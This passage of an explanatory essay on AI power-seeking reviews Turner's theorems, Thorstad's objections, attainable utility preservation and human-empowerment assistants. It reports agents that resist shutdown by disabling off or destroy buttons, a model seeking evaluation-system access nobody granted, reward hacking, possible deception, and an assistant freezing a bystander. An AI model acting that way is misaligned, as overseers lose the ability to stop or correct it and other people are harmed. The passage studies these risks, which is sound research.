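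Thorstad's strongest objection to the theorems is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the dock with a closed network of ten harmless internal states, such as counting different kinds of sheep. The left path now has ten final states and the right path three, so the right path is best in only three cases out of 13. If the theorem predicts behavior well, engineers can prevent agents from avoiding shutdown just by adding Dreamland. If it doesn't, because an agent would regard all the sheep as much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict behavior even before they added it.

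A defender could answer that the difference between a kitchen and a garden matters for many goals, while the difference between two imaginary sheep matters for few. This is plausible, but it requires judging which goals agents are likely to have, and counting options was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

Thorstad makes the same point about people. Someone who can help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. If you rearranged that person's values in every possible way, a crime would come out best more often than helping would, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one. How the person grew up matters far more, and the equivalent for an AI is how people train it.

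The two sides disagree most about what training produces. Thorstad argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid the crudest mistakes. When asked to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. But an AI may know what people want and still not do it, as Turner (2022) argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. GPT-4o was answering a question about an imaginary case, and in the reward hacking tests described earlier, models sometimes broke rules when they acted.

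Turner put the chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless the field changed course. That number doesn't follow from the theorems, and Turner wrote that the thesis doesn't lay out the full case for it. Thorstad's objections show that estimating the risk requires studying how agents learn and what they do, but they don't show that the risk is low.

### Having options and seeking them

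Being given more options is different from seeking them. A delivery robot gains power without doing anything if a company gives it a key to every office, but it is seeking power if it makes a detour to collect the key in case it becomes useful. The two can go together, since an agent that is given access to a computer also gets ways to obtain more access. But having many actions available isn't evidence that the agent will try to obtain more.

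It also matters which options people add. If many robots at the fork each have random rewards, a quarter of them go to the dock. Adding a fourth place on the right makes one in five of the robots that were going to the dock change course, which raises the share going right from 75% to 80%. Adding a second dock on the left instead lowers the share going right to 60%. More options can therefore make an agent less likely to avoid shutdown, if it can reach the new ones only by accepting shutdown. This holds only on average over many goals, because a robot with a fixed goal will change course only if the new place suits that goal better.

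Evidence from trained systems is harder to interpret than either example. The model that tried to get into the AI Security Institute's evaluation systems was seeking access that nobody had given it, as the theorems would suggest. But it was trying to complete one task, and a single incident can't show whether it tends to seek access in general or was looking for any way to finish. Researchers could test this better by offering agents permissions that their task doesn't need and counting how often the agents take them. They could then vary the task and the training to see what changes the rate.

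### Penalizing changes in what an agent can do

Turner also developed a way to discourage power-seeking, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Besides its main task, the agent gets a set of auxiliary goals. It never has to pursue them, but it loses reward for any action that changes how well it could. The reward for action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

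R(s, a) is the reward for the main task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, the main task gives a reward of 1, and λ is 0.67. If the agent does nothing, it could score 10 on each auxiliary goal. It can take a shortcut by pushing a crate into a corner, but it can never move the crate again, which lowers one of the scores to 4. The penalty is 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2. A slightly longer route that leaves the crate free has almost no penalty, so the agent takes that route.

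Now suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it could score only 2 on each goal before the shutdown. If it disables the switch, it could score 10 on each. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0.67 × 16/4, or about 2.7, which is far more than the reward for the task. The formula penalizes this action because it counts gains in ability as well as losses.

Turner tested the method in five small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent could cause harm on the way to its goal by trapping a crate, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. The fourth tested whether the agent, after earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, would put the vase back to cancel out the change. In the fifth, the agent had to avoid stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which versions achieved the best possible result.

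| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalty for losses of ability only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Comparison with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Comparison with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No planning ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

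Each row below full AUP changes one part of the design. The version that compared the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted kept being penalized for the rescued vase, so it put the vase back on the belt to break. Full AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The version without planning disabled the off switch because it looked at only one step at a time, and the benefit of staying on came later.

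The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough. Random goals work because many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue them will often stay able to pursue the right one. Turner also reports that AUP avoided side effects in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of spreading cells, without doing worse at the intended task.

The protection can keep the agent from finishing its task. In the off-switch test, the agent couldn't both leave the switch alone and reach its goal, so the best possible result was to let people turn it off with the task unfinished. If λ exceeds 1, the agent never chooses to finish a task that ends the run, because finishing removes its ability to do anything else.

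AUP also discourages useful widening of the action space. If an agent writes a tool that would let it do 50% better on every auxiliary goal, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.5, or about a third of the reward for the main task. And the formula assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for a car on a highway.

### Giving people more options

AUP measures what the agent can do. An agent could leave its own abilities unchanged while making a person's life harder, for instance by locking a door that only it has the key to. Other researchers have therefore designed assistants that try to increase the number of things a person can do.

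The usual measure is empowerment, the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. If each action always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Eight reachable outcomes give three bits, and doubling the number adds one bit. If eight outcomes are possible but chance alone decides among them, empowerment is zero.

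An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess what the person wants. If the person is in a room with several closed doors, the assistant can open them all. *AvE* (2020) introduced an early method of this kind and tested it with real users. Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation, so the method used a substitute that takes less. The method did no better than an assistant that already knew the person's goal, but it could help when goals are hard to infer.

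Empowerment can be as high for unreliable choices as for reliable ones. Suppose a person has two buttons, and each always produces its own distinct result. This gives the person one bit of empowerment. Now suppose each button instead produces one of two results with equal probability, and the buttons have no results in common. The person still has one bit of empowerment, but can no longer be sure of getting any particular result.

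Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure based on goals instead. For each goal a person might have, the assistant estimates p, the chance that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is

log₂(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

Being able to achieve any one of eight goals for certain also gives three bits. The two reliable buttons give one bit. The two coin-tossing buttons give log₂(4 × 0.25), or zero, because squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes.

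Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from the rest of the space. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is also a simple case of a trained agent obtaining a resource for the options it opens, except that the person gained those options.

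### Why the assistant should not maximize fully

The assistant chooses better actions more often, but doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham's objective is always negative, so one can treat its magnitude as a loss to keep small. In the key-and-door test, the assistant chose each action with probability inversely proportional to the fifth power of its expected loss. If two actions have expected losses of 1 and 2, it picks the first 97% of the time. If the losses are 1 and 1.1, it picks the first only 62% of the time.

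The assistant maximizes the measure only softly because the measure may leave out something important about human power, which full maximization could sacrifice. But unlike a quantilizer, the assistant will usually take a harmful action if it scores much higher on the measure than the alternatives.

The measure can give odd results even in simple cases. Heitzig and Potham derive how many options an assistant should offer someone who makes mistakes when choosing. For one level of human error, the best number is about 19, although the person would then pick the option they wanted only 53% of the time, compared with 83% if they had five options. The person counts as more powerful with 19 options because 19 × 0.53² is about 5.3, while 5 × 0.83² is about 3.5, but many people would probably prefer to have five.

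The assistant also has a reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham find that if a person could either pause or destroy the assistant, it would generally disable the destroy button, because a destroyed assistant could no longer help the person. It might disable the pause button too if it estimated that it was helping enough. So an agent can avoid shutdown even when its only objective is to give people more power. Whether people can stop it depends on its estimate of its own usefulness, which could be wrong.

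Heitzig and Potham describe other side effects. An assistant that does research and shares all its findings could still become more powerful than the people it helps if it understands results that they don't. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs would help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to look for further failures before anyone relies on the approach.

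### When helping one person limits another

Most tests of these assistants involve one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. In its simulations, a user and a bystander move around a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, each trying to reach a series of goals. A trained assistant helps only the user. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions have less influence over the next three steps, on average, than they would with an assistant that acts at random.

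The experiment tested two kinds of assistant in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities. One maximized the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
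| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The last row is the clearest evidence here that a trained agent will take options away from others when that helps its objective. Nobody rewarded the goal-inferring assistant for controlling the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that it froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

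The table also shows that a wider action space doesn't always lead to more harm. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when it could move any box than when it could move only the boxes next to it, perhaps because it had more ways to help without getting in the bystander's way. The assistant's objective also made a large difference when its abilities and the layouts were the same.

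Some of these cases are failures to help rather than interference. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it alone counts as disempowerment. The percentages don't show how much influence the bystander lost. They suggest that the problem is common in crowded spaces, but they don't estimate how often a real assistant would harm someone.

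One remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

A sum can still favor one person heavily. Suppose the user and the bystander can each reach eight outcomes, or three bits. The assistant could raise the user to 64 outcomes, or six bits, while reducing the bystander to two, or one bit. An assistant that maximizes the sum would make this change because the total rises from six bits to seven.

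An agent following Heitzig and Potham's rule would reject this change. The rule is to divide 1 by the effective number of goals each person can achieve, add up the results, and try to keep the total small. The change raises the total from 1/8 + 1/8, or 0.25, to 1/64 + 1/2, or about 0.52. If a bystander has only two options and the user already has at least two, no gain to the user can make up for leaving the bystander with one.

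*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the general form of this rule from a set of axioms. These include that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should count as an improvement, and that adding someone with unlimited power to the group should not change the score. People who reject these axioms can choose a different rule, but any assistant that affects several people needs some way to weigh one person's options against another's.

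A fair rule still protects only the people the assistant takes into account. To include a bystander, the assistant needs to know that the bystander is there and what they can do. A household robot could learn this about the people in its household, but an assistant that books meeting rooms for a manager may never know who else needed a room.
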